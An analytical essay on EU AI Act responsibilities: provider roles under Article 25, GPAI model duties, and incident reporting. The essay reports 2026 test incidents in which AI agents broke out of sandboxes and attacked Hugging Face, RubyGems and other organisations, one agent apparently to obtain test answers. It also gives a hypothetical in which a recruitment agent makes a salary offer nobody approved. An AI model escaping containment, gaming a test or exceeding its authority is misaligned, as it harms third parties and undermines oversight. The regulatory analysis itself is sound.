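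The Joint Research Centre's team recommends monitoring the final decisions for bias, after people have intervened, and not only the AI's recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study's public summary, warns that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

R sees one CV at a time, and a low rank for one person with a two-year break doesn't prove that the ranking is biased. An institution that compares 5,000 applicants can find out in a few minutes whether people with career breaks do worse than others with similar qualifications, and whether R's overrides reduce the gap or widen it. By then, however, E will have sent most of the rejections. R is still the only person who can move A up the list before E fills the job.

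## When does responsibility pass from one company to another?

In the example so far, E has used S's system just as S sold it. But companies often put their own logo on software, feed it their own data, or use it for something the seller didn't intend. Under Article 25 of the Act, each of these steps can make E the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, from the technical file to the declaration of conformity. The article is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it starts to apply to recruitment tools on 2 December 2027.

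### Three ways to become a provider

Paragraph 1, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces with the Omnibus changes, covers distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. Such a company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service (point a)
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk (point b)
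- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk (point c)

E's role changes automatically. No authority has to approve the change, and E doesn't have to intend it or even know about it. E also remains a deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

### E puts its own name on the tool

A staffing company that resells the ranking system to its clients under its own brand would clearly become the provider under point (a), even if it hasn't changed the code. The idea comes from product law, where a supermarket that sells an own-brand kettle is responsible for it as the manufacturer. This reasoning is less convincing if E renames the system "E TalentMatch" and puts its logo on the login page, but only its own recruiters see it. A customised login page may not even count as putting a trademark "on" the system.

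Of the three points, only (a) mentions contracts. It applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated", so E and S can agree that S keeps the provider's duties. It is unclear whether such an agreement binds an authority. S may remain the provider, in which case the authority must go to S, or the authority may still be able to hold E to the duties, and the contract only lets E recover its costs from S. The wording fits the first reading better because it concerns the obligations themselves, but an authority would then have to read a private contract to find out whom to fine.

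### E retrains it on its own hiring data

Suppose E keeps S's name on the system but trains it further on eight years of its own hiring records. E becomes the provider if this is a "substantial modification". The definition, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, requires that the change happen after the system is on the market or in service, and that the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

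Suppose S's technical file allows scores to differ by at most three points between CVs that are identical except for a career break, and S's assessment covers retraining by customers within that limit. If the difference is two points after E retrains the system, E is still only a deployer. If it is eight points, E has gone beyond what S assessed and has probably become a provider. E will know the figure only if it tests the system, so a careless company can become a provider without noticing. S may not notice either, because the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

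Schnurr wrote that paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though they are not responsible for its conclusions. In one of the paper's cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original conformity assessment did not anticipate them.

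Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it periodically on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. It might also adjust the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the seller's settings menu. This can change who gets an interview as much as retraining does, without any change to the code or training data.

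Much therefore depends on how broadly S wrote its initial assessment. If it is broad enough to cover E's changes, S remains responsible for the system as its provider, but if it is narrow, S's customers risk becoming providers as soon as they adapt the product. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for the provider. E may never see what S chose, because E has no general right to read S's technical file.

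M's habit of replacing its model raises a similar problem. If S installs M's new model, S is making the change and must assess the system again if the change is substantial. But if M replaces the model without S doing anything, a literal reading of point (b) could make M, a "third party", the provider of a ranking system it has never seen. It seems more sensible to hold S responsible, since S could have insisted on a fixed version but chose a component that M can change at will.

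A system can also get worse even if nobody modifies it. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second uses the first's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but changes what its scores mean, so the alarms become less reliable. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system, and it is unclear which company should have caught the problem.

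If E becomes the provider, it needs a new conformity assessment. But the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not change.

### The missing guidelines

The Commission has promised guidance on these questions. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the AI Office would write guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to an AI system. The Commission's announcement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also lists guidelines on substantial modification. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website, mentions a consultation covering Article 25 that ran until 23 June 2026, but gives no publication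 date for the guidelines on modification. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version of either set of guidelines.

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines give examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as the EU's guidance on software in medical devices does, and that they explain when a wider use within the same Annex III category is a new purpose. Schnurr also recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. This would suit several of CERRE's corporate members, but the concern is reasonable, since it would be perverse to punish S for fixing a bias.

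The danger is that small updates accumulate. Ten updates that each widen the career-break gap by half a point would take it from two points to seven, though each might look trivial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The extra paperwork seems worthwhile for a system that decides who gets a job.

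### E ranks applicants with a general chatbot

Suppose E decides it doesn't need S's product and licenses a general-purpose chatbot from M instead. One of E's engineers writes a short program that sends the chatbot a fixed prompt, a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist. Schnurr discusses almost the same case and concludes that the company becomes a provider under point (c). E has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered it. E must now document and assess a system whose inner workings it has never seen.

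It is less clear what happens if R simply pastes five CVs into the chatbot and asks which applicant is best. The intended purpose is by definition the use that the *provider* specifies, so it isn't obvious that a user can change it just by using the product differently. If every such use counted, R could turn E into a provider over lunch. If none did, E could avoid the provider's duties by having recruiters type the prompts by hand. Schnurr considers HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates systematically, and finds no clear answer there either, but warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. A sensible test might be whether E organised or knowingly tolerated regular use of the chatbot for ranking, though nothing in Article 25 refers to this. (An AI agent that starts assessing applicants without anyone having asked it to fits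 point (c) even less well.)

E's role also depends on how M advertises its chatbot, because point (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot may already be high-risk if M promotes it for all office work without consistently excluding recruitment. In that case, M would be the provider and E an ordinary deployer. Otherwise, E is the provider.

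### What the original provider still owes

When E takes over, S is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", though it presumably remains the provider of the unmodified copies it sells to others. Under paragraph 2, S must cooperate closely with E and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The original Act left this fairly vague. The Omnibus added that the duty includes, where relevant:

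- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

S must therefore tell E if it knows that its rankings are unreliable for people with career breaks. Paragraph 5 still lets S protect its trade secrets, which might justify withholding source code but would be a poor reason to hide a known fault.

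The initial provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". S can hardly use this exception, because its system is high-risk from the start. But M can exclude high-risk uses of its chatbot and leave E to do the conformity assessment without M's help. Schnurr asks what form such a restriction must take, and whether the provider has to support it with technical safeguards. If M only states the restriction on page 40 of its terms of service and never enforces it, M doesn't seem to have specified it clearly.

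### Suppliers of models and components

Paragraph 4 requires S and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that S needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies this paragraph covers. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duties to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. For S, a useful agreement would require M to announce new versions in advance, share the results of relevant bias tests, and keep the old version running while S tests the new one.

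Paragraph 4 exempts those who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a program for extracting text from PDFs does not have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. If S downloads such a model from a public website, paragraph 4 still requires a written agreement with the developer, who may not know that S exists. The licence might serve as the agreement if it covered the necessary information, but most licences don't cover it.

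S may also get M's model through a cloud company and have no contract with M. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion paper by Schnurr (2026), compares two solutions. S could make a separate agreement with every supplier, however remote, or only with its direct suppliers, who would get what they need from their own suppliers and pass it on. Paragraph 4 mentions only agreements with the high-risk provider, which favours separate agreements. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* refers to components "incorporated by the provider", which Schnurr takes as some support for passing information along the chain.

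Schnurr recommends the chain and would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. This is practical because S can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify. But M would then owe S nothing directly under paragraph 4, and S would depend on what the cloud company had negotiated. Schnurr accepts that the duties further up the chain need more guidance. Suppliers would have to meet only requests that are necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and S could ask for more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks, as M's model clearly would.

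Paragraph 2 has an exception that lets M exclude high-risk uses, but paragraph 4 doesn't. If E builds its ranking tool on M's chatbot despite the exclusion, M may be free of the duty to help under paragraph 2 but still have one under paragraph 4. DATUREX GmbH's *Recital 85* reproduces a passage under which providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with high-risk providers "unless provided otherwise". That wording doesn't resolve the conflict. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use under paragraph 4 as well, but not if they market their product for that use or have knowingly accepted it.

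### Companies that modify a general-purpose model

Article 25(1) applies to AI *systems*. A separate test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose *model*, and it already matters because model providers' duties began in August 2025. Teichmann, citing earlier work by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, describes the point at which fine-tuning (further training on new data) creates a new provider as one of the Act's most significant grey areas.

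The Commission's guidelines, announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), address when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this mainly by computing power, and expects a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

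Suppose M's model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and M used 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train it. The threshold is then 2 × 10²⁴. E fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past applications of about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) each, and goes through them three times, which makes 90 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

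6 × 70 billion × 90 million ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹

This is about one 53,000th of the threshold. E would need roughly 1.1 billion CVs to reach it with three passes through the data. E's fine-tuning can therefore make it the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 while falling far short of making it the provider of a model.

S might train M's model on a huge collection of employment records, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is below the threshold, but a second round of the same size would bring the total to 2.4 × 10²⁴. The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together, so Orrick advises companies to keep track of them.

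The result can also depend on whether S knows how much computation M used. If S can't find out or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ instead for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. If M's model is in the second group, S's first round alone would be about 36 times the limit, but it would be under the limit if M published its figure.

A company that crosses the threshold has a model provider's duties for its modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one presumably does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

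Computation is easy to measure but is a poor measure of how a model's behaviour has changed. Orrick notes that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks even below the threshold, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must then update the documentation. By implication, the original provider must, though it may know nothing about the change. Teichmann suggests considering whether the model's behaviour has changed significantly or the company has fine-tuned it for a high-risk use. These criteria are closer to what matters for A, but companies would find it much harder to tell in advance whether they meet them.

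### Can strong suppliers push the risk onto weak customers?

A small employer has to accept M's standard terms or go without its product. Critics of the Act's approach therefore object that powerful suppliers will use contracts to shift their responsibilities to customers who are less able to meet them. How far suppliers can do this depends on the duty.

| Matter | What a contract can do | What it cannot do |
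|---|---|---|
| S's duties for a system sold unchanged under its own name | Divide the work and the costs | Release S |
| Provider's duties after E rebrands the system | Leave them with S | Possibly, bind an authority |
| Provider's duties after a substantial modification or change of purpose | Forbid the change, or make E pay for breaking the ban | Stop E from becoming the provider once it makes the change |
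| E's duties as a deployer | Buy help with training or logs | Release E |
| Written agreement with a supplier | Define the scope and form of the help | Waive it, in Schnurr's view, for a supplier that paragraph 4 covers |
| Fines | Make the other party reimburse them, if national law allows | Change whom the authority fines |

So the objection is wrong about most of the duties. A contract alone can't make E answer to an authority for M's own failures. But M and S control some of the facts that determine who has which role. S decides how broad its conformity assessment is, and M decides which uses to exclude. M can exclude recruitment by adding one sentence and perhaps losing a few sales, but E can then lose the help it needs to comply.

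Contracts can also shift financial risk between companies. Orrick advises model providers to demand audit rights, reports on any fine-tuning, and compensation for fines that result from the customer's breach. Each demand is defensible, because M can't document changes it doesn't know about. But a small customer that accepts all three may take on a financial risk far larger than the value of the contract.

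In June 2023, Parliament proposed that unfair contract terms about components for high-risk systems should not bind a small business or start-up if another company had imposed them. The final Act has no such rule. It lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for agreements under paragraph 4, but a supplier with enough market power can ignore them. Teichmann wants recommended clauses, similar to those the EU uses for data transfers, that would oblige model providers to warn customers of newly discovered risks and help fix them. Even voluntary clauses would give a small customer something to cite when a supplier insists that its own terms are standard.

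E can protect itself without anyone's consent by using S's system under S's name, for the purpose S specified and within the settings S assessed. S then remains the provider, regardless of the contract's terms.

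## What must the makers of general-purpose models answer for, including during testing?

M has had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, whatever S and E do with its model. A fault in the model can affect every product built on it, and the companies that build those products usually can't see how M trained the model. The Act therefore requires M to explain the model to those companies and to the authorities. It requires more from the makers of the most capable models. In 2026, several such models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model before its release.

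### What every model provider owes

Under Article 53, M must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

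Annex XI requires M's documentation to state what M designed the model to optimise for, as Annex IV does for S's system. M might truthfully write that it trained the model to predict the next word and then to give answers that human raters prefer. If the model also learned to associate career breaks with short stays, that description would not reveal it.

S gets a shorter document that covers the tasks M intends the model for, the acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of the training data, though M may withhold trade secrets. M doesn't have to include tests on CVs, so S must run those itself.

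A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the parameters and architecture, is exempt from the first two duties but must still meet those on copyright and training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The training summary has caused the most trouble so far. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only a brief summary or none. The Commission had just asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules.

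### Models with systemic risk

The additional duties in Article 55 apply to models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. M used 6 × 10²⁴, which is 40% below the threshold. M would reach the threshold if it trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 14 trillion. It would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day it met the threshold or learned that it would. M could argue that its model was an exception.

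The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

A provider in this class must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that "may stem from the development" of the model. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against theft and attack.

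Evaluation can itself create a risk. To find out whether a model can hack into computers, a provider has to let it try, and an attempt that reaches outside the test environment can harm people who had nothing to do with the test. Keeping a model away from other people's computers fits better under the duty to mitigate risks than under the security duty, which may not cover it because it concerns protecting the model itself.

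### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is acceptable. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance until official standards exist, and those that do not must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

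The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all model providers. The chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk, so M can ignore it for now. A signatory must set out in advance, in a written framework, how it will assess risks and which ones it will accept. It then applies the framework to each model and sends the AI Office a report, normally before release. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

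The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a first report may be incomplete, because a provider has to report only what it knows. The provider must eventually add any related patterns its monitoring detects, such as a series of near misses.

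### Who answers inside the company?

Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, a signatory must define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk and assign them to people or bodies at different levels. The Code suggests who might hold each one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and mitigates risks | A risk committee of the board |
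| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

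Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can hack, and the model breaks into a third party's server. The head of research owns the risk and can't shift responsibility to the junior engineer who set up the test. The chief risk officer has to say whether anyone checked the test environment beforehand. The auditors should know whether the company routinely makes such checks, and the board committee should know whether it ever asked about them.

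Ownership thus falls to the executives who gain most from moving fast. This makes sense because they control the research and can change it, but it depends on a chief risk officer who can actually delay a test. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give everyone with these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

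DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because it needs the most clarification. The report, from the Commission department that includes the AI Office, compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist.

The AI Office can see from a signatory's framework who was responsible for what. But the Act's fines for model providers apply to the company, so the head of research answers to the board rather than the AI Office.

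### Tests that reached real organisations

The first of the 2026 incidents, in May, involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that Ruby Central, which runs the registry, stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. The public learned about OpenAI's part in this only in September, from independent security researchers. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

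The best-known incident came in July. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. For the test, it had turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

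Anthropic also disclosed in the summer that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that an outside lab was running that test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

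Most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, but the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in a test. They had to find out what had happened and repair the damage. Liability law, not the AI Act, determines whether they can recover the cost.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Product law usually starts to apply when a company puts something on the market. Several passages of the Act suggest that a model in testing is therefore outside it:

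- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service.
- The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.
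- Under Recital 97, the duties of model providers should apply once their models are on the market.

Article 2(6) is a weak ground for exemption here, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop models to sell them. Article 2(8) is a much stronger one. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act's scope because of the research exemption.

The Commission takes a different view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training.) The Act partly supports this. Article 55 names development as a source of risk. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate models, particularly before their first release, and under Recital 115 they should report a serious incident caused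 by a model's "development or use". A company may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold.

These passages show that the legislators wanted providers to consider risks during development, but it is less clear that they wanted Article 55 to bind a company that never releases its model. The texts can be reconciled if the duties begin at release and the provider must then show that it dealt properly with the risks during development. But under that interpretation, a company that decides not to release a model because it is too dangerous would not have to answer to the AI Office under Article 55 for what the model did in testing.

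| The model at the time of the incident | If duties start with release | If duties cover the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| In testing, with release in the EU later | Not covered yet, though the provider may have to account for the risks afterwards | Covered |
| In testing, and never released in the EU | Not covered | Arguably covered, but it is doubtful whether the developer is a "provider" at all |

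Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The accident at Hugging Face doesn't fit that definition well. The agent broke into a real company's servers, but nobody had planned a trial there.

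One test can also involve models in different legal positions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the pre-release exemption would not apply to it, whether or not it applied to the unreleased model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers, later versions a company develops from the same large pre-training run count as the same model. The Act's obligations would therefore cover an unreleased version of a model already on the market, but might not cover a model from a new training run. OpenAI knows which kind its unreleased model is, but the public does not.

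Experts also disagree about what the AI Office can do before a release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office's new powers include evaluating models before they come out. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus and that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has sufficient legal powers and mainly lacks political backing, money and expertise. But even he referred to restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market".

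The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because the most powerful models often exist only inside the companies that make them, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The reading seems weaker as an interpretation of Article 2(8), and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

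Whether a company must answer for a future incident could depend partly on luck. The models involved might all be unreleased, in which case the company could rely on the pre-release exemption. The harm might also fall outside the definition of a serious incident, which requires one of a few listed harms, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined.

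Fischer and Presta cite the same article by Bastians and Herbosch, but stress that the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover even the Hugging Face attack, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

OpenAI could still argue that an attack with limited damage is not "serious harm to property". But an intruder took control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and a court might well regard that as serious. If the agents had copied users' personal data, the clause on fundamental rights might also have applied. OpenAI and Anthropic have less room to argue about the Code, because the text they signed expressly lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

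OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not the RubyGems incident or the one involving the German-language website. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. According to Euractiv, however, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that no formal report had arrived and that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI, which doesn't establish that a report was required. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" rather narrowly. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting and disclosed further cases.

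Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem in the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a government often needs the report to find out whether these conditions are met. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous capabilities or show that safeguards failed, even if nobody was hurt.

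That would be a better test for the EU too, because the same failure of containment can do more or less damage depending partly on which server the escaped agent happens to reach. A lower threshold would produce more reports of minor events, but a short first notice takes a large AI company very little effort.

Smaller developers may not have this duty at all. Suppose an agent built on M's model breaks into E's applicant database while M is testing it. M does not have to report this to the AI Office under Article 55, because its model does not pose systemic risk. But under the GDPR, E generally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

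### Requests, "investigations" and proceedings

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after the incidents in May and July. Press reports about what it has done since conflict in places, partly because some use "investigation" to mean any official question.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that they concerned security, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor their models after release. The security questions covered measures to stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

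On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

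On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

It is unclear when the two companies received these requests. Inside IT's account could mean that Virkkunen was only naming recipients of the August letters, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October. October fits better with the voluntary documents and with Virkkunen's August remark about a continuing dialogue, though an earlier request on general security is still possible.

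In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. A few days earlier, Fischer and Presta had written that the AI Office had "opened an investigation", which is accurate only in the ordinary sense that officials were looking into the matter. Stanciuc's article of 6 December reports no further step.

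| Step | What it means | OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contact | The company chooses what to share | Yes |
| Request for information | The company must answer or risk a fine, even if nobody has accused it of a breach | Yes, with further questions in November |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission pursues a suspected breach | In preparation, according to Bloomberg |
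| Decision | The Commission imposes a fine or takes other action | No |

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would let the Commission avoid the argument over what "serious" means, but not the one over Article 2(8). The Commission's case would be easiest to make for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. The power to fine model providers took effect after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could object to a fine for something it did in July. That objection would be weaker if the fine were for a continuing failure, such as a report it owed in May and still had not sent in September.

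A fine would not necessarily make the next test safer. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down one model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and possibly restricting their models' internet access until they have solved the safety problems. Uuk also reports that three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of Parliament, urged the EU in an open letter to develop the capacity to verify what providers say about their own models. The AI Office has so far had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts, and outside researchers were the ones who revealed the RubyGems incident.

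## Who answers when an AI agent acts on its own?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Companies and individuals also give agents ordinary jobs, such as ordering supplies, answering customers and recruiting staff. Here, an agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps and acts through other software with limited supervision.

The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that it doesn't need one. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface that makes it an AI system too, so the rules for both models and systems apply. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen said much the same in April. But the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and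 the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

The Commission seems right that AI agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Article 3 covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent that sends an e-mail or books a room does that. This establishes that the Act applies, but not that somebody has a duty at each point where an agent can go wrong. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles, and that agents strain all three assumptions.

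Their article builds on *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the think tank The Future Society. The report divided the work of controlling agents along the value chain. Model providers would build the basic safeguards, system providers would adapt them to a particular use, and deployers would apply them in operation. It also predicted that the technical standards then in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

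### One agent, from the goal to the job offer

Suppose S now sells a recruitment agent built on M's model. A manager at E tells it to fill a warehouse supervisor's post by the end of the month, at a salary of about €48,000. The agent makes a plan, advertises the post, ranks 400 applicants and e-mails rejections to most of them, including A. It finds an online skills test run by company T, which neither S nor E has dealt with, and sends it to the top 20 applicants. Two days before the deadline, the favourite, applicant B, is still hesitating. The agent offers B €62,000 without approval from anyone at E, and B accepts.

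In the table, "2027" marks duties that start on 2 December 2027.

| Step | S's duty as provider | E's duty as deployer | Where the Act has no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager sets the goal | State the intended purpose and supply instructions (2027) | Follow the instructions (2027); support staff's AI literacy | Nobody has to check that the goal is sensible |
| The agent plans | Assess risks, test the system, enable logging (2027) | Assign an overseer and monitor the system (2027) | Nobody has to approve the plan |
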